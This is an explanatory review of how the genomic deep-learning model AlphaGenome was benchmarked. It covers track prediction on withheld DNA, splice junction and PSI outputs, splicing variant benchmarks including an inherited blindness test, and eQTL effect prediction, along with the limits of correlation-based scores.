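Before testing variants, Avsec and colleagues checked how accurately AlphaGenome predicts tracks for DNA it had not trained on. They call this accuracy a prerequisite for predicting the effects of variants. They took the fold-specific models, each trained on three quarters of the genome, and compared their predictions for the withheld test regions with the assay results.

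The distilled student model cannot be tested this way because it was trained on the whole reference genome. The scores are therefore evidence about AlphaGenome's design and training data, and only indirect evidence about the student's weights, which researchers use to score variants.

### The region around *LDLR*

One of the withheld regions is a 1 Mb stretch of chromosome 19 that contains *LDLR*, the gene for the receptor that removes LDL cholesterol from the blood. The measurements come from HepG2, a cell line derived from a human liver tumour.

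Avsec and colleagues show predicted and measured RNA-seq, ATAC-seq and DNase-seq tracks for this region, along with ChIP-seq tracks for H3K27ac and CTCF and a contact map. In a good prediction, the RNA-seq signal for *LDLR* should lie over the exons on one strand, and accessibility (ATAC-seq and DNase-seq) and H3K27ac should peak at active promoters and enhancers. CTCF peaks often lie at the two ends of a loop, which should appear on the contact map as a spot of unusually frequent contact.

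A closer view of 50 kb around the gene adds the splicing outputs, which should agree with the predicted RNA coverage. A predicted splice donor should lie at the exact letter where the coverage drops, and a predicted junction should span the gap before the coverage rises again. The predicted coverage lies over the exons on the correct strand, and the predicted splice sites, their usage and the junctions match it.

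The developers chose this example, which comes from HepG2, one of the most heavily assayed human cell lines. It illustrates the model's output well, but measuring the model's accuracy across the genome requires scores over all the withheld DNA.

### Scores for each readout

Avsec and colleagues ran 24 such evaluations, covering all 11 output types. In each, they compared AlphaGenome with the strongest available model from outside the project, using DNA that neither model had trained on. AlphaGenome did better in 22 of them. They do not name the two exceptions in the paper's main text.

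Most of the published comparisons are relative improvements, meaning the gain as a percentage of the competing model's score. For example, cells can end a gene's RNA at more than one point. On predicting the choice between these end points, Borzoi reached a Spearman correlation of 0.790 and AlphaGenome 0.894. The absolute gain is 0.104, and the relative improvement is 0.104/0.790, or 13%. (AlphaGenome has no output type for RNA ends, so its prediction comes from the RNA-seq coverage.)

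Readers can infer little about how good either model is from a percentage improvement alone. An improvement of 15% could take a correlation from 0.40 to 0.46 or from 0.80 to 0.92. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, a model beaten by 15% scored at most 1/1.15, or 0.87. For yes-or-no tasks, Avsec and colleagues adjusted the percentage to account for the score expected from random guessing. For example, if an auROC rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the gain is 7% of the original score but 25% of the part above chance.

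For transcription initiation, AlphaGenome was compared with ProCapNet, the specialist model for PRO-cap. The task includes predicting how many RNAs begin in a region and the exact letters where they begin. AlphaGenome's correlation for the number of RNAs was 15% higher than ProCapNet's, which must therefore have been at most 0.87, since a correlation can't exceed 1. AlphaGenome's longer input may explain part of the gain. ProCapNet takes only about 2 kb of DNA, which includes the motifs that position a start site but leaves out most of the enhancers that affect how often transcription starts there.

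For accessibility, the published comparison with ChromBPNet concerns the shape of the signal. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions along the DNA, the measured p and the predicted q:

D = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, so lower is better. If the DNase cuts in a tiny region are split evenly between two letters, a prediction of 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.007, while a prediction that puts all the cuts at the first letter gives 0.31.

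AlphaGenome improved on ChromBPNet by 1.6% for ATAC-seq, which is close to a tie, and by 9.5% for DNase-seq. ChromBPNet is a strong baseline here because its users train a separate model for each experiment, while AlphaGenome is one network that also predicts thousands of other tracks. Nagai and colleagues note that single-task models like ChromBPNet often do well on data resembling their training data and worse on data that differ.

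Reproducing the sequence preferences of the enzymes used to measure accessibility improves a model's accessibility scores, because these preferences distort the measured tracks in both withheld and training DNA.

On contact maps, AlphaGenome's correlation was 6.3% higher than Orca's. Orca also takes inputs of a megabase or more, so a longer input doesn't explain the improvement. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, Orca's was at most 0.94. For differences in folding between cell types, the improvement was 42.3%.

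Researchers can test predictions of gene expression by comparing predicted and measured RNA-seq coverage along the DNA, or by comparing a single amount of RNA for each gene. Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome predicts overall expression levels well, but predicts less well how a gene's expression in one cell type differs from its usual level. It still improved on Borzoi by 14.7% in predicting these cell-type differences.

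For histone marks and transcription factor binding, the main text reports strong correlations between predicted and measured tracks in both human and mouse, but gives no percentages. The correlations were also strong when the developers analyzed different sample types and data sources separately. For ChIP-seq, the correlations compare 128 bp bins, so they show whether the model places a peak correctly to within about a hundred letters, but not whether it has identified the letters that a factor binds.

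In the count of 22 wins out of 24, an improvement of 1.6% counts the same as one of 42.3%. The comparisons are also between complete systems, which differ in training data, input length, size and tuning effort. Nagai and colleagues warn that uneven tuning can confound comparisons between models, and that differences in performance often come from many small choices. The count is good evidence that AlphaGenome was the best general choice for predicting tracks when the paper came out, but weak evidence about which part of the design was responsible.

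### How new the withheld DNA is

Genomes contain many duplicated genes and repeated sequences, so DNA withheld from training may closely resemble DNA in the training set. Nagai and colleagues point out that holding out whole chromosomes does not prevent this, because similar sequences can lie on different chromosomes. A model could score well by recalling a near-copy, and its score would overestimate how well it handles unfamiliar sequence. AlphaGenome's developers discarded test windows that overlap training windows, but this does not remove copies from elsewhere in the genome.

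These tests use DNA withheld from training, but the cell types, assays and laboratories are the same as in training. A high score therefore does not establish that the model would predict a new experiment equally well.

Measurement error lowers a model's score. If a laboratory repeats an assay, the two tracks will not match perfectly, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with either. A correlation of 0.8 can therefore be close to the best possible for a noisy assay but mediocre for a clean one.

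### Why a good track score is not enough

Suppose a gene's exons take up 10 positions out of 100. The measured RNA coverage is 80 at five of these positions, 120 at the other five, and 0 everywhere else. A program that only recognises exons, and outputs 100 at every exon position and 0 elsewhere, would have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the measurements.

Suppose a mutation halves the gene's RNA, so the exon values become 40 and 60. If the program's output does not change, it has missed the mutation's entire effect, yet its correlation with the new measurements is still 0.98 because correlation ignores scale.

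Much of the variation along a genome is between promoters and ordinary DNA, or between exons and introns, so a model that only recognises those features will correlate well with the tracks. AlphaGenome does far more than that, but its scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI for Biologists* that the rules governing biological sequences are largely unknown, so when any model does well on a test, it is hard to tell whether it has learned general principles or a shortcut that works on that test.

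*Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* (Sasse, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested Enformer using genome sequences and brain RNA from 839 people. The researchers first gave Enformer the reference sequence around each of 13,397 genes and adjusted its outputs to fit brain RNA data. The predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the genes' average expression. Among genes in regions that Enformer had not trained on, the correlation was 0.51.

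They then gave Enformer each person's own sequence around a gene and checked whether it predicted higher expression in the people who had higher expression. Across 6,825 genes, the correlation averaged 0.01. The correlation was statistically significant for 598 genes, but for 195 of these it was negative, so Enformer had the direction of the effect wrong. Enformer did predict some genes well, such as *DDX11*, for which the correlation was 0.85 and the prediction depended on the same single variant that fine-mapping had identified as the cause.

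Sasse and colleagues also trained a very simple network, with a single convolutional layer and 40 kb of input. Its correlation across genes was 0.57, almost the same as Enformer's. Like Enformer, it had trouble predicting the direction of expression differences between people. The test across genes hardly distinguished the two networks and did not reveal this shared problem.

One likely reason is that the two tasks depend on different parts of the DNA. Sasse and colleagues suggest that promoters largely determine which genes a cell type expresses, while distant elements seem much more important for differences between people. Most of the variants that drove Enformer's predictions were close to the transcription start site. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) suggest in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* that the lack of genetic variation in the training data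 may be another reason. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* describes similar results for Enformer and three other models with data from 421 people, so the problem is not limited to one model or one group of people.

Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested AlphaGenome on 300 genes in GTEx donors. The correlation between predicted and measured expression across donors was positive for 2,459 combinations of gene and tissue and negative for 971. That is 72% positive, compared with 45% for Enformer. Older statistical methods trained on people's own data still did better than AlphaGenome.

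Experiments that deliberately change DNA give similar results. *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaGenome's predictions with the measured effects of mutations. The correlation was 0.53 for mutations in short regulatory sequences attached to a reporter gene, and 0.62 for mutations that affect splicing. The model predicts a good part of a mutation's effects, but neither correlation could have been worked out from its scores on withheld DNA. Bjerregaard and colleagues similarly argue that a model used for design may separate highly active genes from weakly active ones without identifying which edit would produce a desired change.

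Nagai and colleagues attribute the gap to how far the test sequences are from the training data. Withheld regions are natural DNA from the same genome. Single-letter variants differ slightly from natural DNA, rearranged motifs differ more, and artificial sequences differ most. They argue that because training covers only a narrow and biased sample of possible sequences, strong results on withheld regions do not guarantee reliable predictions for altered sequences.

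Their argument also gives a reason to interpret poor results on variants cautiously. Many variant tests compare a model's predictions with a different kind of measurement from the one it trained on, such as a reporter assay or a statistical association across people. Assays differ in noise and bias even when they measure the same biology, so part of a low score may come from the mismatch. Tests on withheld DNA mostly avoid this problem and are a good way to check whether a model has learned to predict an assay. A model that fails them is unlikely to be useful for variants.

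### Which readouts have variant tests

The 24 evaluations on withheld DNA cover every readout, but the paper's 26 variant evaluations leave some out. The main text describes no variant evaluation that compares predicted changes in transcription initiation, histone marks or contact maps with measured changes. One reporter-assay test uses histone predictions as inputs to a formula that predicts the reporter's activity.

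*CLASH (Chromatin Loop Across-sample Score Harmonizer)*, a 2026 study by Ranparia, Fudenberg and Chaisson of how DNA folding differs between people, includes a small test of AlphaGenome's contact maps. The researchers measured folding in cell lines from five people and had AlphaGenome predict contact maps from each person's two copies of the DNA at a few example sites. The model correctly predicted differences in loops where people's CTCF binding sites had different sequences. It missed differences that came from methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that is not part of the model's input. These examples do not give an overall accuracy. The missing input matters because, among 151 places where loop strength varied strongly between the cell lines, methylation and CTCF motif strength were each associated with the variation in 36% of cases.

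*Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* compares AlphaGenome's variant scores, including those for four histone marks, with changes in a reporter assay. This assay measures how strongly a piece of DNA drives gene expression, so it cannot confirm that a variant changes the histone marks as the model predicts.

Success on one readout is some evidence for the others, since all of them depend on the same embeddings. If the model correctly predicts that a variant closes chromatin at a site, its prediction that H3K27ac falls there becomes more believable. But this evidence is indirect, and a large share of the output depends on it. The three readouts with no variant test of their own make up 29% of the human tracks. Transcription factor binding makes up another 27%, and its variant tests cover only one factor, SPI1.

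| Readout | Human tracks | Variant tests in the paper's main text |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 667 | eQTLs, links between enhancers and genes, variants that change where RNAs end |
| Transcription initiation | 558 | None |
| Chromatin accessibility | 472 | Accessibility QTLs, a reporter assay |
| Histone modifications | 1,116 | None of their own; one of the inputs in the reporter-assay test |
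| Transcription factor binding | 1,617 | Binding QTLs for SPI1 |
| DNA contact maps | 28 | None |
| Splicing | 1,472 | Splicing QTLs, rare variants in people with abnormal splicing, disease variants, a reporter assay |

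## Tests on splicing

Seven of the 26 variant evaluations in the AlphaGenome paper concern splicing, which Avsec and colleagues describe as one of the main ways that variants cause disease. Google DeepMind (2025) gives spinal muscular atrophy and some forms of cystic fibrosis as examples of such diseases. AlphaGenome has three output types for splicing, more than for any other readout, because one number per DNA letter cannot describe how a cell cuts and joins an RNA.

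### Sites, usage and junctions

The first output, splice sites, gives each DNA letter five probabilities that add up to 1: four for being a donor or an acceptor on each of the two strands, and one for being neither. These probabilities are the same for every tissue. In a 2025 preprint with the full methods, Avsec and colleagues say they trained this output on the donors and acceptors found in any of the RNA-seq samples, so a site that only neurons use counts as much as one that every cell uses.

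The second output, splice site usage, predicts how often cells in a given tissue use a site:

usage = reads that use the site / (reads that use the site + reads that skip it)

If 30 reads use a donor and 10 skip it, its usage is 0.75.

The third output, splice junctions, predicts a count of split reads for each donor–acceptor pair. These counts indicate which donor the cell joins to which acceptor, which usage alone does not. Suppose an intron has two possible donors, D1 and D2, and two possible acceptors, A1 and A2, each with a usage of 0.5. The cell might join D1 to A1 in half of the RNAs and D2 to A2 in the other half, or it might join D1 to A2 in half and D2 to A1 in the other half. The usage values are the same in both cases, but the RNAs are different and may produce different proteins.

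To predict this count, the junction head takes the single-letter embeddings of a donor and an acceptor and reduces each to 512 numbers. It rescales these numbers with weights specific to the tissue, then adjusts them for the positions of the two sites, so the prediction can depend on the length of the intron. The predicted count for donor D and acceptor A is

n(D, A) = ln(1 + exp(d · a))

where d and a are the two adjusted lists of numbers. If d · a is 3, the count is 3.05, and if it is −3, the count is 0.05. (The counts are on a normalised scale, so they can be fractions.)

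A megabase contains about a trillion pairs of letters, so the head considers only likely splice sites, with a maximum of 512 per strand during training. To score a variant, the software collects sites in the affected gene from three sources: RNA-seq data, the model's predictions for the reference sequence, and its predictions for the alternative sequence. The predictions for the alternative sequence allow the head to score junctions at sites that the variant creates. Because some sites come from RNA-seq data, junction scores depend partly on measured splice sites as well as the DNA sequence.

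In the tests on withheld DNA, the head also received the positions of measured splice sites. Avsec and colleagues report a high correlation between predicted and measured junction counts in these tests, which is evidence that the model can predict how strongly cells join known sites. The separate test of the splice site output measures how well the model finds the sites.

### PSI5 and PSI3

Junction counts rise and fall with the amount of RNA a gene makes, so researchers often convert them into proportions called PSI ("percent spliced in"). PSI5 is the share of a donor's split reads that go to a particular acceptor. PSI3 is the share of an acceptor's split reads that come from a particular donor:

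PSI5(D, A) = n(D, A) / Σ n(D, A′), summing over all acceptors A′

PSI3(D, A) = n(D, A) / Σ n(D′, A), summing over all donors D′

Suppose a gene has three exons, and cells sometimes skip the second. D1 and D2 are the donors at the ends of exons 1 and 2, and A2 and A3 are the acceptors at the starts of exons 2 and 3.

| Junction | Split reads | PSI5 | PSI3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1–A2 (exon 1 to exon 2) | 60 | 60/80 = 0.75 | 60/60 = 1 |
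| D1–A3 (skips exon 2) | 20 | 20/80 = 0.25 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| D2–A3 (exon 2 to exon 3) | 80 | 80/80 = 1 | 80/100 = 0.80 |

A quarter of the splicing at D1 skips exon 2, compared with a fifth at A3. The two estimates differ because sequencing does not sample every junction equally. During training, the loss compares both predicted proportions and the predicted total count at each site with the measurements.

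Google DeepMind's *Deriving PSI3/5 values from splicing scores* works through an example using the model's predictions for T cells in the region around *APOL4*. The model predicts that 63% of the splicing from one donor goes to one acceptor, 22% to another five letters away, and 15% to a third, more distant one. Predictions in bins of 32 letters, like Borzoi's, would usually merge the first two acceptors.

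### What earlier models predict

SpliceAI predicts whether each letter is a splice donor or acceptor. For a variant, it reports four numbers: the gain and loss of a donor, and the gain and loss of an acceptor. Pangolin predicts splice site usage, and *Integrating single-cell sQTL mapping with deep-learning splicing prediction identifies causal variants* describes its output for a variant as the largest gain and the largest loss in usage nearby. Borzoi has no splicing output, so researchers must infer splicing from its predicted RNA coverage.

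None of the three predicts junctions, so identifying the abnormal RNA takes another step. *SpliPath enhances disease gene discovery in case-control analyses* describes a method that matches SpliceAI's predictions to junctions seen in RNA-seq data. A predicted loss of a known site matches a junction that skips it, and a predicted gain matches a junction that uses the new site. SpliceAI often makes several predictions for one variant, and a junction may match only some of them. AlphaGenome predicts the junctions directly, along with site probabilities, site usage and RNA coverage.

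### Two variants seen in people

The first example in the paper is a deletion of four letters in the gene *DLG1*, on chromosome 3. In GTEx donors with this deletion, RNA from the tibial artery, a blood vessel in the leg, skips an exon. Avsec and colleagues ran AlphaGenome on the sequence with and without the deletion. With the deletion, the model predicted much less use of the exon's splice site and sharply lower RNA coverage over the exon. The predicted junctions connecting the exon to its neighbours disappeared, and a new one joined the neighbours directly.

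Exon skipping should produce all of these changes. Because the outputs share the same embeddings, their agreement helps a researcher interpret the prediction but does not independently confirm it. The GTEx RNA does confirm it, since it shows the same drop in coverage over the exon.

The size of the drop is harder to compare. The GTEx carriers are heterozygous, so they have one copy of the gene with the deletion and one without. Even if every RNA from the altered copy lacked the exon, coverage over the exon would fall by only about half, because the normal copy would still produce RNA that includes it. AlphaGenome's prediction for the altered sequence has no normal copy to dilute the effect.

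The second example is a G-to-C change in *COL6A2*, on chromosome 21, seen in RNA from the aorta of a heterozygous person. It disrupts the splice donor at the end of an exon and creates a new one nearby. Cells that use the new splice donor keep some letters normally removed with the intron, which makes the exon longer. AlphaGenome predicts both the new junction and the extended exon.

Both variants weaken an existing splice site, but the *DLG1* exon is skipped while the *COL6A2* exon becomes longer. The predicted splice junctions distinguish these two outcomes, which a score for the weakened site alone would not.

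AlphaGenome probably did not learn the new *COL6A2* junction from the training data. The developers kept a junction only if its read count was above 1 at the 90th percentile of GTEx samples, so roughly a tenth of the samples had to contain it. A junction found in one donor would not pass this filter, so the model would have to predict it from the sequence.

These selected examples illustrate the kind of hypothesis the model can provide, but they cannot establish how often it is right. Avsec and colleagues also used in silico mutagenesis to look for the sequences behind such predictions. Around exon 9 of *U2SURP*, the DNA letters that most influenced the predicted junctions matched known splicing motifs.

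### Combining the outputs into one score

Ranking many variants requires a single number for each. Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* gives the formula for the composite score:

splicing score = largest change in site probability + largest change in usage + (largest change in a junction) / 5

The first two terms lie between 0 and 1. The third is the absolute log ratio of the two predicted junction counts, divided by 5. The log ratio often reaches about 5, so the division keeps it from dominating the sum. For example, if a variant lowers a donor's probability from 0.95 to 0.10 and its usage from 0.90 to 0.20, and the largest log ratio for a junction is 3, the score is 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.60, or 2.15.

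Each of the composite score's three terms is the maximum over all genes and tracks, so the terms can come from different sites or tissues. The score is therefore suited to detecting that a variant changes splicing somewhere, but a researcher has to look at the separate outputs to find out what changes.

### The seven benchmarks

AlphaGenome beat the best earlier model on six of the seven splicing benchmarks in the paper. The developers used 15 chromosomes to choose how to score variants and reported results for the other eight, to avoid tuning the method to the test data.

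One benchmark uses fine-mapped splicing QTLs from GTEx. It matches 21,514 variant-tissue pairs with an equal number of controls at similar distances from splice sites. AlphaGenome ranked the causal variants better than the other models did, both among variants within 10 kb of the nearest splice site and among those within 200 bp.

Traces of a common variant's effect may already be in AlphaGenome's training data, which complicates this test. The model's GTEx tracks average RNA from all the donors, including those with the alternative alleles. The tracks could show that splicing at a site varies, but not which variant is responsible.

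Two more benchmarks use rare variants in GTEx donors. The positives lie within 250 bp of a splicing outlier, a junction whose use in one person is highly abnormal. Of more than a million rare variants, 5,819 are positives. AlphaGenome did best both when the developers used its scores directly and when they trained a small classifier on those scores and on whether the tissue normally uses the splice site. For the second comparison, they retrained AbSplice, an earlier method that combines several predictors, on the same variants. Some positives may not have caused the abnormal splicing near them.

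Three benchmarks come from ClinVar, a public database in which laboratories classify variants as pathogenic or benign. Avsec and colleagues divided the variants into three groups:

- Deep intronic variants, here more than 6 bp from a splice site, together with synonymous variants more than 3 bp away. A synonymous variant changes a gene's coding DNA but not the protein's building blocks.
- Variants closer to a splice site than those limits.
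- Missense variants, which change one building block of the protein, if AlphaMissense predicts that they are likely benign. AlphaMissense is a Google DeepMind model that predicts whether missense variants are harmful, so this filter removes many variants that cause disease by damaging the protein.

The last benchmark is MFASS, a minigene assay. A minigene is an artificial gene into which researchers insert an exon and some of the surrounding DNA. The experiment measured the share of RNAs that included each exon, with and without a variant. A variant counts as disruptive if it changes this share by at least 0.5.

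| Benchmark | Positives | Negatives | auPRC by chance | AlphaGenome | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar: deep intronic and synonymous | 1,628 | 95,269 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.64 (Pangolin) |
| ClinVar: near splice sites | 7,155 | 47,354 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.55 (Pangolin) |
| ClinVar: missense | 5,108 | 100,031 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.16 (Pangolin, DeltaSplice) |
| MFASS | 1,040 | 26,464 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

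AlphaGenome leads by 0.02 on all three ClinVar benchmarks, though rounding alone could put the true gap anywhere between 0.01 and 0.03. On MFASS, Pangolin leads by 0.03, while SpliceAI and DeltaSplice, another specialised splicing model, both score 0.49. AlphaGenome and Pangolin are close to equal at ranking variants like these.

Comparing the scores with chance is more informative than looking at the margins. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the deep intronic and synonymous variants are pathogenic, so chance would give an auPRC below 0.02, and 0.66 is a strong result. For missense variants, 0.18 is several times better than chance but still far from a perfect score of 1. Many of the pathogenic missense variants may harm the protein in ways that AlphaMissense missed, and no splicing model could identify those.

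MFASS has the advantage of testing each variant directly, whereas a ClinVar label can rest on several kinds of evidence. But MFASS tests the exon in a minigene, outside its natural gene. Most of the megabase that AlphaGenome normally takes as input is absent from the experiment, so the long input is less likely to improve its predictions.

The junction score alone beat earlier methods on five of the seven benchmarks. The exceptions were MFASS and the deep intronic and synonymous group in ClinVar. Avsec and colleagues take this as support for modelling junctions. The result is reasonable evidence that the junction output contains useful information, but comparing complete systems does not isolate the benefit of predicting junctions.

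### An independent test on inherited blindness

*Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity* (Shitik, Zolotikov and colleagues, 2026) independently tests AlphaGenome on variants from patients with inherited retinal dystrophies, a group of diseases that cause blindness. It covers only variants more than 50 bp from an exon. Such variants can create a splice site inside an intron, so that the cell includes a piece of the intron in the finished RNA.

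The test compared 36 pathogenic variants found in patients with 103 benign variants from the general population. Experiments had confirmed 10 of the pathogenic variants, and the other 26 had a pathogenic or likely pathogenic label in ClinVar.

| Model | auROC (95% confidence interval) | auPRC |
|---|---|---|
| SpliceAI | 0.917 (0.843–0.977) | 0.880 |
| Pangolin | 0.916 (0.843–0.982) | 0.891 |
| AlphaGenome | 0.902 (0.813–0.970) | 0.881 |

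The differences between the three models are not statistically significant. With only 36 pathogenic variants, the test could not have detected a small advantage for any model. The benign variants were also closer to splice sites on average, so Shitik and colleagues repeated the test with 108 other benign variants, matched to the pathogenic ones by distance from splice sites. AlphaGenome's auROC rose to 0.927, between Pangolin's 0.920 and SpliceAI's 0.933.

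Scores based on evolutionary conservation did little better than chance, with auROCs of about 0.56. These scores measure how little DNA has changed between species, but a variant can create a harmful splice site in DNA that evolution has not preserved, so they can miss it.

AlphaGenome, SpliceAI and Pangolin all missed the same three of the 10 experimentally confirmed variants. All three variants are in the gene *ABCA4*, and they scored 0.01 or less with SpliceAI and zero with Pangolin. Shitik and colleagues suggest that the variants disrupt sequences that regulate splicing instead of creating a strong new splice site. Without these variants, AlphaGenome's auROC rose to 0.944, SpliceAI's to 0.953 and Pangolin's to 0.962. A low splicing score is therefore weak evidence that a deep intronic variant is harmless.

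Google DeepMind has not yet recommended a cutoff for AlphaGenome's composite score but notes that variants scoring above 1 generally have a large effect. In this test, a cutoff of 1 would have flagged more than half of the benign variants, whose median score was 1.76. Their scores may be high because the composite score takes the largest change over hundreds of tracks, which can be high by chance. At the best cutoff for these data, 2.14, AlphaGenome detected 83% of the pathogenic variants and correctly cleared 92% of the benign ones. Pangolin, at its own best cutoff, also detected 83% but cleared 99%.

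Those percentages are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoffs on the same variants they used to test them. *ABCA4* accounts for a large share of the patients' variants, so the results may not apply equally to other genes. Laboratories may also have used older splicing predictors when assigning the ClinVar labels, which would favour models such as SpliceAI both here and in the ClinVar benchmarks from the AlphaGenome paper.

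### Intermediate and tissue-specific splicing

Most of these tests require predicting whether a variant disrupts splicing, which is easier than predicting how much of a gene's RNA changes. Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGenome needs to improve at predicting intermediate splicing levels, where cells use a splice site in only some of a gene's RNAs. They also report that it captures tissue-specific splicing in some cases but misses finer differences between tissues.

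A high correlation can hide the first weakness. Suppose that cells always use four splice sites, never use another four, and use the last two 30% and 70% of the time. A model that predicts the first eight perfectly but swaps the values for the last two still has a Pearson correlation of 0.92, even though it misorders the only sites where splicing varies.

Both weaknesses matter for variants with partial effects. For example, a variant might lower an exon's inclusion from 90% to 60% in muscle but have no effect in the liver. Whether the variant causes disease may depend on the size of the change and the tissue where it occurs. AlphaGenome's splicing predictions are currently more reliable for judging whether a variant disrupts splicing than for estimating how much RNA it affects in a particular tissue.

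## Tests on genetic differences between people

Splicing tests mostly check whether a model can identify damaging variants. Natural genetic differences between people can also be used to test whether it predicts the direction and size of a variant's effect. If people with one allele make less of a gene's RNA than people with the other, a model of gene regulation should predict a decrease, and ideally how large it is.

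### What natural variation can test

People inherit neighbouring variants together, so most variants associated with a gene's expression don't affect it. *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* (Sun, Mews and colleagues, 2026) compared model scores with eQTLs, which are variants associated with gene expression, in the blood of 668 people from three ancestry groups. For the 235 non-Hispanic white participants, the data contained 290,846 significant variant-gene pairs across 3,722 genes, or about 78 variants per gene. If one or two of the 78 affect the gene, a perfect model would score the rest near zero, and its scores would correlate poorly with the measured associations.

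AlphaGenome's scores correlated poorly across the full set of variants. For variants within 3 kb of a transcription start site, the Spearman correlation was 0.14 in African American participants, 0.11 in non-Hispanic white participants and 0.03 in Caribbean Hispanic participants. For fine-mapped variants within the same distance that had at least a 0.9 probability of being the cause, it was 0.75 in the African American group and 0.80 in the non-Hispanic white group. The Caribbean Hispanic group had too few such variants. These correlations are imprecise because the two groups had only 85 and 178 fine-mapped variants at all distances combined. But the gap between the full set and the fine-mapped variants is wide enough to explain why developers test their models on fine-mapped variants.

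Even with fine-mapping, a variant's large effect in one cell type can look small in a tissue sample, which averages over its cell types. If a variant halves a gene's RNA in cells that supply a tenth of the tissue's total for that gene, the total falls by only 5%. Single-cell eQTL studies avoid this problem by measuring cell types separately.

The tests consist mainly of common variants, which seldom have severe effects, because most rare variants occur too few times in a study to establish an association. A study of 1,000 people includes 2,000 copies of each chromosome, so a variant with a frequency of 0.1% would occur about twice. About 85% of GTEx donors have European ancestry, according to Sun and colleagues, so many variants that are common only in other populations are also missing from the tests.

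### The variant near *APOL4*

Researchers compare AlphaGenome's predictions with the measured effects of variants such as rs9610445, an A-to-C change near *APOL4*. GTEx estimates this variant's effect on expression as −0.709, and AlphaGenome's score is −1.52. Both values indicate lower expression with the C, but they are in different units. GTEx rescales each gene's expression across donors before looking for associations, so −0.709 is roughly the change in standard deviations for each copy of the C. AlphaGenome's score is the logarithm of a ratio. If the logarithm is natural, as the notation in Google DeepMind's documentation implies, predicted RNA with the C is about 22% of its level with the A.

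Avsec and colleagues averaged the measured RNA coverage separately for people with two A's and people with two C's, so the second group has no normal copy of the gene to dilute the effect. AlphaGenome's prediction reproduces the lower coverage in that group. The variant is also a known splicing QTL, which supports the explanation from in silico mutagenesis that it breaks a splice donor and leads to an abnormal RNA. However, the example was hand-picked, and it lies on chromosome 22, which the developers used to choose their scoring methods and not for the final tests.

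### Expression QTLs

The main expression benchmark contains 6,208 fine-mapped GTEx variants on the eight test chromosomes. Many affect a gene in several tissues, which gives 17,675 combinations of variant, gene and tissue. For each combination, Avsec and colleagues compared the measured effect with the expression scores for that gene and tissue from AlphaGenome and from Borzoi, the best earlier model.

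| Measure | Borzoi | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size (Spearman correlation) | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Effect size, only variants with extreme scores | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Direction (auROC) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Share of eQTLs recovered at 90% direction accuracy | 19% | 41% |

The last row is probably the most useful in practice. A researcher can ignore variants with small scores and raise the cutoff until 90% of the remaining predictions have the right direction. Out of 1,000 eQTLs, that would leave 410 for AlphaGenome and 190 for Borzoi. AlphaGenome's predictions of direction are less reliable for the other 590.

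AlphaGenome also did better than Borzoi on insertions and deletions. Both models became less accurate as the distance between variant and gene increased, and AlphaGenome's advantage beyond 35 kb was small. When AlphaGenome gave a distant variant a very high score, it usually predicted the direction of the effect correctly.

Another test measures how well AlphaGenome identifies which variants affect expression at all. It uses equal numbers of causal variants and variants that fine-mapping has nearly ruled out. Causal variants tend to lie closer to the start of the gene, so the developers matched the two groups by distance to prevent a program that only measured distance from scoring well. AlphaGenome's zero-shot auROC was 0.68, about the same as Borzoi's, so the model ranked a non-causal variant above a causal one in about a third of pairs. The auROC rose to 0.75 when a classifier combined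 scores from several readouts.

AlphaGenome's advantage over Borzoi therefore lies mainly in predicting what a causal variant does, rather than in identifying the causal variant. The blood data give a similar picture:

| Ancestry group | Causal variants scored by AlphaGenome | Borzoi auROC | AlphaGenome auROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Caribbean Hispanic | 51 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
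| Non-Hispanic white | 130 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Both models scored highest in the African American group, even though most GTEx donors have European ancestry. Sun and colleagues caution against concluding that the models work better on African American genomes. People with African ancestry tend to inherit DNA in shorter blocks, which makes it easier for fine-mapping to identify the causal variant. More accurate labels for causal variants would raise any good model's score. On average, fine-mapping narrowed an association to 22 candidate variants in this group, compared with 44 in the non-Hispanic white group and 53 in the Caribbean Hispanic group.

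### Direction is easier than size

The correlation of 0.49 for effect size depends on predicting the direction of effects correctly as well as their size. Over all 17,675 combinations pooled, the Spearman correlation was 0.50 when the effects kept their signs, but it fell to 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues compared only the sizes.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose eight variants have these effects:

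| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Predicted | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Every prediction has the right direction, but the predicted sizes are unrelated to the measured ones. A true effect of size 1 is as likely to have a predicted size of 2 as of 1. The Spearman correlation is zero for unsigned effects but 0.8 for signed effects, because all the positive effects rank above all the negative ones in both rows.

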